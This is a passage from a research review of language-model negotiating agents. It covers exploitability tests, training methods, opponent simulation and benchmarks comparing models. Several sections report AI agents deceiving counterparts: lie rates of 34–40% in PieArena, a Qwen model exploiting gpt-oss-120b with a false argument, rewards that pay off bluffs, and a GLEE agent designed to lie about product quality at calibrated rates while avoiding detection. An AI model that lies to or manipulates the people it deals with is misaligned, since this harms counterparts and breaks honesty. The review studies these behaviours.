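The researchers also measured exploitability directly by training a new agent to earn as much as possible against a fixed one. When the fixed agent was gpt-oss-120b with low reasoning effort, a much smaller Qwen model started to exploit it after about 50 training steps. The Qwen model sometimes claimed that it should get the coins because scissors beat rock, and gpt-oss-120b accepted this. Against a fixed agent trained with Advantage Alignment, the new agent found no such weakness and learned to cooperate.

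The researchers removed parts of the method one at a time to see which mattered. One part was a store of the agent's earlier versions, which served as its counterpart in half of the training games. In a game about dividing several items without messages, agents averaged 111 points with this store and 83 without it, almost exactly the greedy result. Removing the store made no clear difference in Trust-and-Split. When the researchers kept the store but set β to zero, every run became greedy, so practising against varied versions of itself was not enough to make an agent reciprocate.

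The method is not yet reliable. In each of the two division games, two of eight training runs still ended in greedy play. All three attempts with another model, Olmo 3, broke down and produced malformed text, although the researchers had not adjusted the settings for that model. The training also requires access to the counterpart's rewards, which are easy to obtain in a simulation but rarely available with a real negotiating partner.

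### Judging an agent against a population

Cross-play avoids the blind spots of self-play tests, but an agent's average score still depends on which opponents are included. Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues address this with a meta-game in their 2025 workshop paper, *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*. They treat the choice of agent as a strategy, estimate how each agent does against the others, and look for an equilibrium, a mix of agents in which nobody would gain by switching to another agent.

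The demand game shows what this adds. Suppose the population can include a "fixed" agent that always demands 5, a "tough" one that always demands 7, and an "adaptive" one that takes whatever a fixed demand leaves and splits evenly with its own kind. These are the units that the agent in each row earns:

| Agent | Against fixed | Against tough | Against adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 5 | 0 | 5 |
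| Tough | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Adaptive | 5 | 3 | 5 |

The fixed and adaptive agents both score 5 in self-play, so the test cannot distinguish them. A population made up entirely of fixed agents is an equilibrium. So is a population of 40% tough and 60% adaptive agents, where both types average 4.2. A fixed agent entering this mixed population would average only 3.0. Its regret, the amount it loses compared with the best available choice, would be 1.2.

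Smithline and colleagues applied this approach to nine language model variants, several simpler programs and an agent trained by reinforcement learning, which negotiated over how to divide items that each side valued differently. OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o had the lowest exploitability and the best balance of total gains and fairness. A rigid strategy, also called Tough, exposed systematic weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models. Adding strategic advice to the instructions reduced obvious mistakes.

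These rankings apply to models from 2025 and to one set of opponents. Adding a new kind of agent can change the equilibrium, and with it the regret of every other agent. Even so, including one stubborn program in the population can reveal a weakness that would not show up in any number of games between copies of the same agent.

### Whether training caused the rigidity

An agent that behaves rigidly in a self-play test may do so for reasons other than self-play training. Shah and colleagues tested off-the-shelf models, so their house-sale results cannot show why the models made offers in fixed patterns. To attribute rigidity to self-play training, researchers need to test an agent against the same outside counterparts before and after that training.

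By that standard, the evidence is mixed. In the trading game, the Qwen model's win rate against a fixed opponent fell during self-play, which is fairly direct evidence of harm. The 2017 agents also reached fewer deals with people after reinforcement learning, but their training partner was frozen, so this probably happened because they had practiced against a partner that gave in too easily. GPT-3.5 became much better at reaching deals with people, at least at first, because it had started out barely able to play.

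A gap between self-play and cross-play is not enough to show a loss of flexibility either. GPT-3.5 reached deals with a copy of itself 96.4% of the time and with people 76.5% of the time, but part of the gap came from human error, such as not reading long messages to the end. An agent can also become more flexible and still do better with a copy than with a stranger.

Training an agent against a fixed opponent instead of a copy of itself does not necessarily help. *MARSHAL* (2025) found that agents trained against fixed expert opponents in board and card games did worse on unfamiliar games than agents trained by self-play. The buyer that Liu and colleagues trained against a fixed seller transferred better. Against GPT-5.4, a seller it had not trained against, it closed 75% of its deals and scored 0.408, while GPT-5.4 as the buyer scored 0.182. Both buyers scored roughly half of what they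 had scored against the ordinary seller, so GPT-5.4 was probably just a harder seller to bargain with.

The setting matters as well as the counterpart. In *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026), an agent trained only in isolated negotiations made far fewer deals once rival agents competed for the same scarce customers. Training against rivals prevented this drop, but the agent trained this way failed because some of its numerical inputs after training did not match those it had seen during training. A test between two isolated agents would not have revealed this error.

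## Methods that make agents adapt or hold firm

No negotiating strategy is the best response to every counterpart. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves this for two simple games, a sale and an exchange of resources. For any strategy the agent might use, the proof constructs a counterpart that defeats it. The counterpart accepts if the agent opens with the message it is least likely to send, along with an offer that doesn't leave the counterpart worse off. Otherwise the counterpart ends the talks.

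If there are 1,000 possible messages, the agent sends the password at most once in 1,000 negotiations on average, so it earns at most a thousandth of what was available. In the researchers' sale, the seller's cost is $43 and the buyer's budget is $63, which leaves $20 to bargain over. The agent would average 2 cents or less, while one that always opened with the password and asked for the whole bargaining range would gain $20 every time.

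The proof covers even agents that adapt during a negotiation, because this counterpart leaves before the agent can learn anything. But no real seller behaves like this, so the proof doesn't show how much a good general strategy would lose in practice. The researchers therefore also wrote seven sets of instructions, including cunning, desperate, fair-minded and tit-for-tat versions, and paired them with one another, but none was consistently the best. So a method that improves an agent's results against one group of counterparts may not help, or may do harm, against another.

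### Rewarding a buyer for its share of the surplus

The buyer that Liu, Chen and colleagues trained is the clearest example of a cure for capitulation. In each of 60 training rounds, it negotiated over 64 products, eight times each, or about 30,700 negotiations in all. The seller was the same Qwen model without the training. The researchers needed no human examples or ratings, only a formula for the score:

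Score = (budget − price) / |budget − cost|

When there is a bargaining range, this score is the buyer's share of the surplus. Without one, a deal scores below zero, with a floor of −1. For example, if the budget is $56 and the cost is $60, a deal at $60 scores −4/4, or −1. The paper describes this penalty as graded between −1 and 0, but the seller never sells below cost, so every deal without a range scores exactly −1. The buyer therefore has a strong reason to leave, which scores zero.

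The program that ran the talks also blocked any reply in which the seller broke its own limit. Without this check, the buyer could have learned to profit from the seller's mistakes.

Liu, Chen and colleagues divide the training into four phases:

| Training rounds | Buyer's opening offers | Results |
|---|---|---|
| 0–12 | Fall sharply from near the full budget | Surplus share rises |
| 12–20 | Become too low for the seller | Deal rate reaches its lowest point and the score stalls |
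| 20–30 | Rise slightly | Deal rate recovers |
| 30–60 | Fall again | Deal rate stays near 90% and the score keeps rising |

In the second phase, negotiations deadlocked because the buyer had learned that low offers lead to better prices but made them so low that sellers usually refused to deal. A few very good deals offset the many failures, so the average score stalled instead of collapsing. A developer who stopped training at round 15 would have an agent much like the 2017 agent that repeated its demands until people gave up.

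The researchers attribute the fourth phase to persuasion, because the buyer made low offers again without losing deals and its conversations grew longer. But the buyer also had 30 more rounds to learn which prices this particular seller would accept and how many refusals to expect first. To separate the two explanations, researchers could replay the trained buyer's offers with plain messages such as "I offer $25". If the seller still accepted as often, the improvement would come from the offers rather than from persuasion.

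Training raised the buyer's average score from 0.013 to 0.766 on 128 products it had not seen before. The seller was the same as in training, so this result shows only that the buyer could handle new products. The test against GPT-5.4 is better evidence that it could handle new counterparts. In that test, the untrained buyer scored −0.274 and offered more than its budget in 32% of negotiations, while the trained buyer scored 0.408 and never exceeded its budget.

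In the figures for GPT-5.4, the trained buyer's score and surplus share are both exactly 0.408, although it closed only 75% of its negotiations. The paper defines surplus share over completed deals only, so a share of 0.408 should give a score of about 0.306. The reported share probably counts failed negotiations as zero, as it must in the tests with hostile sellers. In that case, the buyer captured about 54% of the surplus when it reached a deal. If the share does cover only completed deals, the buyer's score would be about 0.306, still above the 0.167 that GPT-5.4 scored as the buyer.

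The trained buyer also kept its lead against hostile sellers, though it failed to reach a deal with the unyielding seller 60% of the time. The method requires thousands of simulated negotiations in which the developer knows both sides' limits, and it rewards a successful bluff as much as an honest offer. The researchers trained only a buyer, in sales with a single price to settle and no outside option. They didn't test it on people, who may remember an opening offer as low as $10 for a $70 cologne.

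### A conflict between imitation and reward

Firmer agents do not always close fewer deals. In Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, o3 had both the highest surplus share and the highest deal rate in each role. As a seller, it opened at about three times its cost, while the other four models opened at about twice theirs. It then gave up 55% of its remaining margin per round, faster than any other seller. At that rate, a seller with a cost of $30 that asked for $90 would ask for $57 in the next round. The least firm buyer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had the smallest surplus share (24%) and the lowest deal rate (86%).

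Bergemann and colleagues then tried to train smaller Qwen models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, to bargain well. They first had DeepSeek-R1 negotiate with itself and trained the Qwen models to imitate its side of the conversation turn by turn. They then used reinforcement learning, in which each model negotiated against GPT-4.1 as either buyer or seller and attempted each scenario eight times so that the algorithm could compare the attempts.

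The first stage, imitation, taught the models to hold out for good terms. This roughly doubled their share of the surplus but lowered their deal rate. Reinforcement learning then taught them to close deals, which restored the deal rate but lost some of the surplus.

The researchers trace the conflict to the reward, which did not distinguish sensibly leaving from irrationally accepting a loss, so training gave the agent no reason to prefer leaving. About 35% of their scenarios have no bargaining range, which means leaving is often the right choice. Every profitable deal also received a higher reward than a failed negotiation, so the agent learned to favor agreement in general.

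Liu, Chen and colleagues may have avoided the problem because their reward formula gives −1 for a loss and zero for an exit. But they also used a larger model, skipped the imitation stage and trained only a buyer against a weaker seller, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the reward.

GPT-4.1 may also have been a poor training partner. In the tournament, it sold at a loss to o3 in 11.5% of the cases where there was no bargaining range. An agent that practises against such a seller could learn to keep pushing when it should leave.

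Imitation did have one benefit that carried over to opponents absent from training. It made the models' surplus share more even across cheap and expensive products. This suggests the models had learned to scale their offers to the item's value instead of memorising prices. To fix the conflict, Bergemann and colleagues suggest an explicit penalty for breaking one's own limit, a wider range of training opponents, and a reward that teaches agents to respect their limits before it teaches them to seek surplus. They leave all three to future work.

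### Simulating the counterpart before each move

Training sets an agent's habits before it meets the counterpart. Liu, Wang and colleagues instead leave the model unchanged and have the agent do more computation during the negotiation. Their method is for parties that negotiate with each other repeatedly. It targets two failures described earlier, in which the agent repeats the same pattern of offers or forms a correct belief but doesn't act on it.

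The idea comes from fictitious play, a procedure from game theory. A player counts how often its opponent has made each move, then chooses the best response to those frequencies. In the demand game over 10 units, for example, suppose the counterpart has demanded 7 in six games and 5 in four. Against those frequencies, demanding 3 earns 3 units every time, while demanding 5 earns 5 units in 40% of games, an average of 2, so the player should demand 3.

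The "smooth" version adds some randomness to the choice so that the opponent cannot predict it. Over many games, the player's average result comes close to that of the best single strategy in hindsight. The limit on the gap between them shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of games, so playing four times as many games halves it.

In a conversation, however, the counterpart almost never sends the same message twice, and the agent cannot compare every possible reply. Liu, Wang and colleagues therefore approximate both steps with language models:

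1. A second language model reads the record of past negotiations, summarises the counterpart's habits and plays its part. When unsure, it assumes the reply that would be best for the agent.
2. The agent thinks of five different strategies and drafts a move for each.
3. For each draft, the program simulates the rest of the negotiation between the agent and the imitation counterpart and records the result.
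4. The agent sends the draft with the best simulated result, then repeats the process on its next turn.

For example, a buyer with a $63 budget might compare bids of $45, $50 and $55. If the simulated talks end in deals at $52, $50 and $55, the buyer bids $50, which has the largest predicted gain ($13). The agent has to use what it knows about the counterpart, because the simulation turns that knowledge into a predicted result for each bid.

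The agent's choice of strategy depends on how accurate the imitation is. If the imitation's predicted probabilities are off by at most 2 percentage points on each of the counterpart's five turns, the simulated result can be off by up to 10% of the possible gain, or $2 when $20 is at stake. The paper states that the agent's loss from this choice cannot exceed the same total error, but the correct limit is twice as large. For example, an offer worth $10 might appear to be worth $8, and one worth $6.50 might appear to be worth $8.50, so the agent would pick the second and lose $3.50.

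The optimistic assumption encourages the agent to try demands whose outcome it can't predict. This makes sense if there are 19 more negotiations in which to use what it learns, but in a single negotiation with a seller who really cannot go lower, the same optimism could lead to a deadlock.

Giving a model the history of past negotiations does not seem to be enough to improve its results. In one experiment, two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash negotiated the same sale 20 times for each of the 49 pairings of the seven sets of instructions, and were told to reflect on past results and improve. In most pairings, the agent earned about as much in the last five negotiations as in the first five. However, both copies had the history and were dividing a fixed $20, so both could have improved without either earning more.

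The researchers then compared simulation with methods that use less extra computation. The table shows how much each method changed a model's reward compared with its ordinary play. The paper gives no units, but they are probably percentage points of the bargaining range, because if they were dollars, a gain of $18.50 would be nearly everything available.

| Model and role | Longer reasoning | Model picks among five drafts | Simulation picks among five drafts |
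|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, buyer | +2.0 | +0.7 | +3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, seller | −1.5 | +2.1 | +2.8 |
| Qwen3, buyer | −0.4 | +4.1 | +10.0 |
| Qwen3, seller | +11.2 | +18.1 | +18.5 |
| Llama 3.3, buyer | not available | −1.8 | +4.8 |
| Llama 3.3, seller | not available | +10.6 | +14.7 |

Simulation has the highest figure in every row, but the margins of error are mostly between 1 and 3 points. For the Claude and Qwen sellers, its lead over asking a model to pick the best draft falls within those margins. It helped the Qwen and Llama buyers more clearly.

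Much of the gain also came from having varied drafts, because a buyer cannot find a good offer through simulation if all its drafts make nearly the same one. Simulation added 10.0 points when the Qwen buyer first thought of five strategies and then drafted from them, but only 1.6 when it generated the five drafts independently.

Telling the model in a single long prompt to imagine all the conversations generally did worse than running them separately. It even lowered the Claude agent's reward by 11 points in one version of the resource exchange.

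The main drawback is the extra computation. With four drafts, Gemini used about 11 times as many tokens (the chunks of text that a model processes) as in ordinary play, and its reward rose by 12.1. With ten drafts, it used about 29 times as many, but its reward rose by only 12.7 over ordinary play. The simulations can run in parallel, so reply time increases much less than token use.

The method kept its advantage when the other side's limit changed in every negotiation, and against agents that used three earlier methods of learning from experience. But the counterparts were all language models, and none was told to lie or refuse nearly every offer. A deceptive counterpart might exploit the imitation by conceding easily in small deals and then standing firm in a large one. The method helps little in a first meeting, when there is no history to imitate.

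### Feedback from a broader score

A simpler approach is to tell the agent how well it is doing. In Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, the feedback comes from a score for buyers that combines three quantities:

Score = 1.01 × surplus share + 0.88 × negotiation power + 1.10 × match

Negotiation power is the fraction of the gap between the seller's first price and the seller's cost that the buyer bargained away. Match measures how closely the item bought resembles the one the buyer wanted, by comparing numerical representations of their descriptions. The researchers showed 180 people pairs of negotiations, asked which one in each pair was better, and set the weights in the combined score to fit their answers. This score predicted their choices better than profit alone did.

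Using the score in prompts or in fine-tuning reportedly raises deal rates. The aim is to make buyers pursue what people want from a negotiation, including the right product, and attend more closely to the opponent. But the score may be a poor guide for an agent that gives in too easily. Suppose the seller's cost is $30, its first price is $70 and the buyer's budget is $56. A buyer that gets the item it wanted for $56 saves none of its budget, yet it scores 0.88 × 14/40 + 1.10, or about 1.41 out of 3.

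An inflated opening price also raises the buyer's score. A buyer that pays $50 scores about 1.78 if the seller opened at $70, but about 1.97 if the seller opened at $100, because it appears to have bargained the seller down further. Such feedback could teach an agent to be satisfied with a large discount from an absurd price, which is what a seller using an extreme anchor wants.

AgoraBench tests buyers in nine simulated markets, including a monopoly, sales paid in instalments, and a seller with a bad reputation. In eight of the nine, either party may misrepresent facts such as product quality. Four of the five models tested scored higher as buyers in the basic deceptive market than in the honest one. Gemini 1.5 Pro's score, for example, rose from 1.20 to 1.39.

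The score uses the buyer's stated willingness to pay, even if the camera turns out to be defective. A buyer that believes a false claim about quality and negotiates a good discount therefore gets full credit, so the result doesn't show that the buyers saw through the lies. To test whether buyers were fooled, the researchers would have to score the deal by what the product is really worth.

In AgoraBench, GPT-4o-mini also withdrew its own concessions, a weakness that is easier to correct. It offered $480 for a camera, lowered its offer to $475 and then $450, then returned to $480 and bought it. A rule against withdrawing concessions, like the one in TERMS-Bench, would prevent this without any training.

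The feedback is easy to add to a prompt, but setting the weights required a survey, and fine-tuning requires data. The published baseline covers only GPT-3.5, two GPT-4o models and two Gemini 1.5 models, all at least two years old. It also doesn't show whether buyers guided by the score would hold out against a seller who refuses to concede.

### Calculating the offer separately from the message

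If tone makes a language model concede, one remedy is to stop the model from setting the price. *Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE* (Arnold, 2026) describes an agent in which a conventional program calculates every move and the language model only writes the accompanying message. Arnold entered this agent in the GLEE Competition, where agents play economic games against people and other agents.

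The program has to estimate facts that the counterpart keeps private. In one game, two players divide a sum that loses value with each round of delay. The formula for the proposer's share is:

Share = (1 − counterpart's patience) / (1 − own patience × counterpart's patience)

Patience is the fraction of a payoff's value that remains when it arrives a round later. The program starts with a range of possible levels for the counterpart's patience. After each demand, it gives more weight to the levels that would have predicted that demand.

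This went wrong when the program gave one offer too much weight. A single demand raised its estimate of a counterpart's patience from 0.819 to 0.92. For an agent with a patience of 0.9, that change cuts the share it should ask for from 69% to 47%. The opponents that caused such jumps were often erratic, so their offers were weak evidence of their patience. Arnold's remedy moves the estimate only part of the way after each offer. In a test against a consistent opponent, this cut the average error after three offers from 0.053 to 0.023.

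In sales, the program uses the concession formula from Faratin and colleagues and takes each rejection as proof that the price was outside the counterpart's limit. The program ignores angry words, but a counterpart can still mislead it by refusing good offers. The cologne seller, whose cost was $23.24, rejected $50, and a buyer using this rule would have concluded that the seller's limit was above $50.

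A third game tests honesty. The seller knows whether a product is good and recommends it or not, and the buyer decides whether to buy. The program starts from the highest rate of lying that a rational buyer would tolerate. In the used-car example, 60% of cars have a sound gearbox and are worth $10,000, while the rest are worth $6,000. At a price of $9,000, the rate is:

Rate of lying = (0.6 × 1,000) / (0.4 × 3,000) = 50%

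At this rate, a recommended car is worth exactly $9,000 on average, so the buyer has no reason to refuse it. But the formula assumes that the buyer has no memory. Many opponents in the competition did remember, and discovering one lie could stop them from buying for the rest of the game. Arnold therefore limited lying in the first three rounds and stopped it after three refusals in a row.

As a buyer, the agent had the opposite problem. It tracked how often each seller's recommendations had proved good but occasionally gave distrusted sellers another chance. Arnold removed these second chances, which had produced a good product only 4.2% of the time in 102 games, compared with 76.3% for purchases from trusted sellers.

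To test the agent more systematically, Arnold wrote 11 scripted opponents and ran 13,200 games. The agent did worst in sales against a "hardliner" that never moved from an extreme price, with a median score of −1, the lowest possible. This score is weak evidence of how well the agent handled the hardliner, because the agent could rarely accept the fixed price at a profit. Failed talks scored −1 even when no good deal existed, so the agent got the same score for correctly walking away as for a deadlock.

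Arnold also replaced the program's estimates of its opponents with fixed assumptions, which shows what the estimates were worth:

| Game | With estimates | With fixed assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing a sum | 0.238 | 0.234 |
| Sale | −0.251 | −0.262 |
| Recommending a product | 0.269 | 0.312 |

Estimating the opponent made almost no difference in the first two games and lowered the average score in the third. Arnold argues that the same caution that lowered this score protected the agent from deceptive sellers in the competition, but did not measure how much the estimates helped there. The agent finished 55th of 198 teams.

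Some of the simpler rules may matter more against inflexible counterparts. The agent accepts a profitable offer once the offer stops changing, and accepts any profitable offer at the last opportunity. These rules prevent many deadlocks, but a counterpart that discovers them can repeat a high price and wait. This risk was small in the competition, where opponents usually met only once or twice, but a supplier that deals with the same purchasing agent every month would have time to discover the rules.

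This approach takes few resources to run but a lot of work to design, because each game needs its own formulas and Arnold kept finding opponents that violated the formulas' assumptions. It also works only for negotiations that a formula can describe.

### Checking messages before they arrive

The last method leaves the agents unchanged and adds rules for the conversation. Companies are adopting standards such as Google's Agent2Agent protocol, which lets agents from different developers exchange messages but does not check whether an offer makes sense. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, add a formal set of permitted moves, such as offer, accept and reject, along with rules about whose turn it is and when the talks end. A separate program checks each message against the rules and tries to repair violations before the counterpart sees them.

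The researchers tested two language models with 30 negotiations per condition. In free conversation, one model reached agreement about 97% of the time and the other about 93%. With the structured protocol, both reached 100%. The improvement amounts to about one negotiation for the first model and two for the second, which could easily be chance. An earlier analysis had suggested a larger benefit, but the researchers then found that their software had missed some agreements in the free conversations. Adding the checking program made outcomes less variable for both models.

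Albayaydh and Zhao also tested whether rules that remove the incentive to lie make agents honest. In their auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so no bidder can gain by bidding more or less than the item is worth to it. Suppose the item is worth $50 to the agent and the highest rival bid is $40. The agent pays $40 whether it bids $45 or $50, but it would lose the item if it bid $35. If the rival bids $55, the agent would have to pay $5 more than the item is worth to it to win.

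One model bid its exact value in all 30 auctions, while the other did so in only one (3.3%), although its bids were usually close. The item still went to the bidder who valued it most in every auction, so the inaccurate bids did not affect who won. But the rules alone did not produce truthful bidding, even though bidders could not gain by lying. Agents have much more reason to lie in ordinary bargaining, where stating a false limit often benefits them.

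Checks like these address muddled commitments, such as when the cologne seller named a price in its message but formally rejected the offer. They require little computation and no retraining, but the agents have to communicate through a system that enforces the rules. They can't reveal whether a seller's claimed minimum is true or stop an agent from conceding too much through valid offers. The method is also unproven with more than two parties. In a task where three agents had to divide goods fairly, only 4.2% of trials succeeded.

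## Whether stronger models reason more robustly

Many of the failures in these experiments come from small or old models, so they may disappear as models improve. But a stronger model could win most of its negotiations and still have habits that a determined counterpart can exploit. Winning a tournament doesn't rule this out, because a tournament measures how an agent does against ordinary opponents, and exploitability depends on the worst opponent it could meet.

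### From GPT-4's losses to GPT-5's wins

In early tests, the more capable model sometimes bargained worse. Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Agency Through Negotiations*, had five models negotiate with one another over one or two issues, such as the rent in a tenancy agreement. GPT-3.5 was the strongest overall, while GPT-4 ranked near the bottom in many categories. When the two sides had opposite interests on a single issue, both models reached agreement a little under 60% of the time, but GPT-3.5 got 61% of the payoff in its deals and GPT-4 got 46%. GPT-4 did best in the deals it reached when interests were partly aligned, but it reached such deals less often than the other models did.

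Stronger models have since become much better bargainers. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PieArena*, tested models on cases adapted from business-school negotiation courses, with talks limited to six rounds:

| Case | What the parties negotiate | Who negotiated |
|---|---|---|
| SnyderMed | A job offer with several terms | Students with students, models with copies of themselves |
| Main Street | The price of a property | Students with GPT-5 |
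| Top Talent | A job offer with seven terms | Students with GPT-5, models with other models |
| Twisted Tree | A single price | Models with other models |
| Z-lab | A licence with payments that depend on approval | Models with other models |

The students were finishing an MBA negotiation course. In Main Street, GPT-5 captured 60.3% of the surplus in 68 completed deals. In Top Talent, the students captured slightly more than GPT-5, with 53.8% of the surplus in 40 completed deals, but the difference could be due to chance. The students had just received coaching on this kind of case.

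The researchers call this "AGI-level performance", which goes too far. GPT-5 was always the buyer in Main Street, so some of its advantage may come from the role. With only 40 deals in Top Talent, the lack of a clear difference doesn't prove that GPT-5 and the students were equally good. The students also had no particular reason to look for weaknesses in GPT-5, so the results show how well it does against competent people but not against people trying to exploit it.

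SnyderMed measured how much total surplus the two sides found. Pairs of students averaged 0.874 on a normalised scale, compared with 0.960 for GPT-5 and 0.800 for Claude Opus 4.5, each negotiating with a copy of itself. The researchers then gave the models a planning aid that tracked what each side seemed to want and set goals and tactics for each round. Claude's score rose to 0.903, while GPT-5's barely improved, and no model scored significantly below the students any more.

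The aid in *PieArena* worked better than the one in the simulated car sale, where making agents plan a trade before every offer did not help. The *PieArena* aid also tracked the counterpart's preferences, which may explain the difference, but the models and cases also differed.

*PieArena* also screened 326 models and removed those that failed basic tests, including any that could not reliably walk away when there was no bargaining range. Only 13 models were in the final tests, including some frontier models added later. Because of this screening, the results can't show how common such basic failures are among models in general.

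### Better arithmetic but not fewer lies

Some weaknesses disappeared in newer models. In *PieArena*, GPT-4.1 got 5.4% of its calculations right, while GPT-5 got 99.6% and GPT-5.2 got all of them. Most models never accepted a deal worse than their outside option, and even the least reliable, ERNIE-4.5, avoided such deals 95% of the time.

Honesty did not improve in the same way. The lie rate was about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro and about 34% for GPT-5.2, compared with 11% for Grok-4. Lying was often more common when price was the only issue. For example, the rate for o4-mini-high rose from 6% in cases with several issues to 47% in the price-only case. The researchers suggest that arguments about price alone rely on claims the other side cannot check, such as costs or rival quotes.

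Lying also seems to have brought little benefit. Zhu, Cui and colleagues describe a strong association between lying and surplus, but they estimate a gain of 3.2 percentage points for each one-unit increase in the gap between two agents' lie rates. If they measure the rate from 0 to 1, an agent that lied 20 percentage points more often than its counterpart would gain only about 0.6 points.

Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave their final answers in a valid format only 68% and 62% of the time, respectively. They often added an explanation to an otherwise correct contract. A company's software might reject such a contract, but this is a failure to follow instructions rather than a failure to bargain, and a developer could probably fix it by removing the extra text.

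### What a weaker agent costs its user

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, measured how much people could lose by using a weaker agent. They had nine models haggle as both buyers and sellers over electronics, vehicles and property, at five budget levels. OpenAI's o3 was the best bargainer overall, and GPT-3.5 was the worst.

The researchers used DeepSeek-R1 as their example of a strong agent. When it bought from GPT-3.5 instead of a copy of itself, the average price fell by 14%. When DeepSeek-R1 was the seller, weak buyers paid 1% to 2% more than DeepSeek-R1 did as the buyer.

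The paper describes the 14% as a drop in the seller's earnings, but it is a drop in the sale price, and profit could fall by much more. If an item costs the seller $70 and the price drops from $94 to $81, the profit drops from $24 to $11, or by more than half.

Better bargainers sometimes went over budget more often than weaker ones. o3 did so 2.7% of the time, compared with 0.4% for the much weaker GPT-4o-mini, though Qwen2.5-7B (11.8%) and GPT-3.5 (6.3%) overspent more often than either. A user who chose an agent only by the prices it obtained could therefore end up with one that overspends more often.

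Some buyers paid more than the list price when they had money to spare. This often happened after the seller asked about their budget and they revealed it, despite instructions not to do so unless necessary. The DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3 did not make this mistake. Across all the models, buyers with larger budgets got smaller discounts. Zhu, Sun and colleagues interpret this as settling too early, but part of the gap may be automatic, since a buyer whose budget is below the list price can only afford a discounted deal.

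Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) found a similar gap when agents traded real goods on people's behalf. Each of 69 employees got $100 and told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell. The agents then traded without further human input in four parallel markets, one of which was real. In two of the markets, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as their agent.

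For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large because the average price was about $20. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

People did not seem to notice when they had the weaker agent. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, they rated the deals 4.05 on average when Opus represented them and 4.06 when Haiku did. A user who judges a deal by how fair it seems may therefore never learn that another agent would have got a better price.

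Instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically clear effect on prices or on the chance of a sale. The study had only 782 deals across the four markets, so it could have been too small to detect a slight effect. Warmth and dominance also explained little of the variation in payoffs in the much larger MIT competition.

Anthropic compared its own models, used by its own employees, in a market that it did not make especially adversarial. The experiment shows that a stronger agent can get better terms in ordinary trading, but it did not test agents against counterparts that try to manipulate them.

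### Winning a tournament while being exploitable

Suppose three agents bargain over the $26 range in the $56/$30 example. Every negotiation ends in a deal, and each pair plays both roles. The table shows each agent's average gain, first against the other two and then against a counterpart that plays the best response to it:

| Agent | Against A | Against B | Against C | Tournament average | Against a best response | Exploitability |
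|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | $14 | $18 | $16 | $0 | $13 |
| B | $12 | – | $14 | $13 | $11 | $2 |
| C | $8 | $12 | – | $10 | $6 | $7 |

The benchmark for exploitability is again an even split, or $13 each. Agent A wins the tournament but is also the most exploitable, because it gives up the whole bargaining range when a counterpart refuses twice. Agents B and C never refuse twice, so the tournament doesn't reveal this weakness.

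A may still be the best choice if few counterparts know about its weakness. If a fraction x of counterparts play the best response and the rest resemble the other agents in the tournament, then:

A's average gain = 16 × (1 − x)

B's average gain = 13 × (1 − x) + 11 × x

B does better when x is above 3/14 (about 21%). The value of x is unlikely to stay fixed, because when a company uses the same agent with thousands of suppliers, they all have a reason to look for its weakness and can share what they find. Finding one may not take long, since the small Qwen model learned to exploit gpt-oss-120b.

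### Tests against theory and simple programs

*Are LLM Agents Exploitable Negotiators?*, a paper listed by the machine-learning conference ICLR, proposes testing directly whether agents can be exploited. The agents play against rational and adversarial opponents in auctions, markets and public goods games, where researchers can calculate the equilibrium strategies. According to the abstract, the agents concede too much and are vulnerable to anchors and strategic pressure. The abstract includes no model names or figures, so it is weak evidence about how exploitable the strongest models are.

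Departing from equilibrium can also leave players better off. Suppose four players each have $10, and a game doubles whatever they put into a shared pot and divides it equally. A player gets back only 50 cents for each dollar it contributes, so in equilibrium nobody contributes and each keeps $10. If all four contribute everything, each ends up with $20. But a player who contributes everything can be exploited, since with three free riders it ends up with $5 while they get $15 each. A useful test therefore has to measure what an adversary gains as well as how far the agent is from equilibrium.

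Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Rationality*, looked for anchoring in newer models by repeating the NegotiationArena games with six models available in late 2025. In self-play sales, the rank correlation between the seller's first price and the final price was 0.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 0.72 for GPT-4 in the original study. The researchers conclude that better reasoning has not removed the bias.

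The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers converted the opening and final prices to positions in the bargaining range, which varied from game to game. Suppose every seller opened at 50 and sold at 45. If the seller's limit is 20 and the buyer's is 70, these prices are 60% and 50% of the way through the range. If the seller's limit is 40 instead, they are 33% and 17%. Both positions fall although neither price has changed. This matters because Ríos and colleagues also found that many sellers opened at 50 or another round number whatever their cost.

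Still, the final prices were close to the opening prices, which suggests that the buyers bargained little. A seller might exploit this by opening at 75. The researchers did not test such a seller, so they can't tell whether the buyers would follow an extreme anchor or refuse it.

They also paired the models with one another, and the stronger ones tended to win. In the game about dividing a sum, Gemini 2.5 Pro made the first offer to GPT-4.1 mini and kept an average of 83 out of 100. But a model that did well in one role did not always do well in the other. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the second-best seller but a poor buyer.

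Simple programs can also expose weaknesses. *Cattle Trade* (Müller and Müller, 2026) adapts a card game in which four players collect sets of animals by bidding in auctions and making hidden offers to one another. Players can bluff by offering worthless cards. The researchers ran 242 games with seven inexpensive language models and three fixed-rule programs.

A program that kept track of everyone's cards and money ranked above six of the seven models, and one that simply tried to complete sets ranked above five. Only Gemini 3 Flash clearly did better than all three programs, winning 73% of its games in the main comparison. Weaker models sometimes bid more money than they had, which the programs never did. In one game, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite challenged another player for a goose when it had no money cards.

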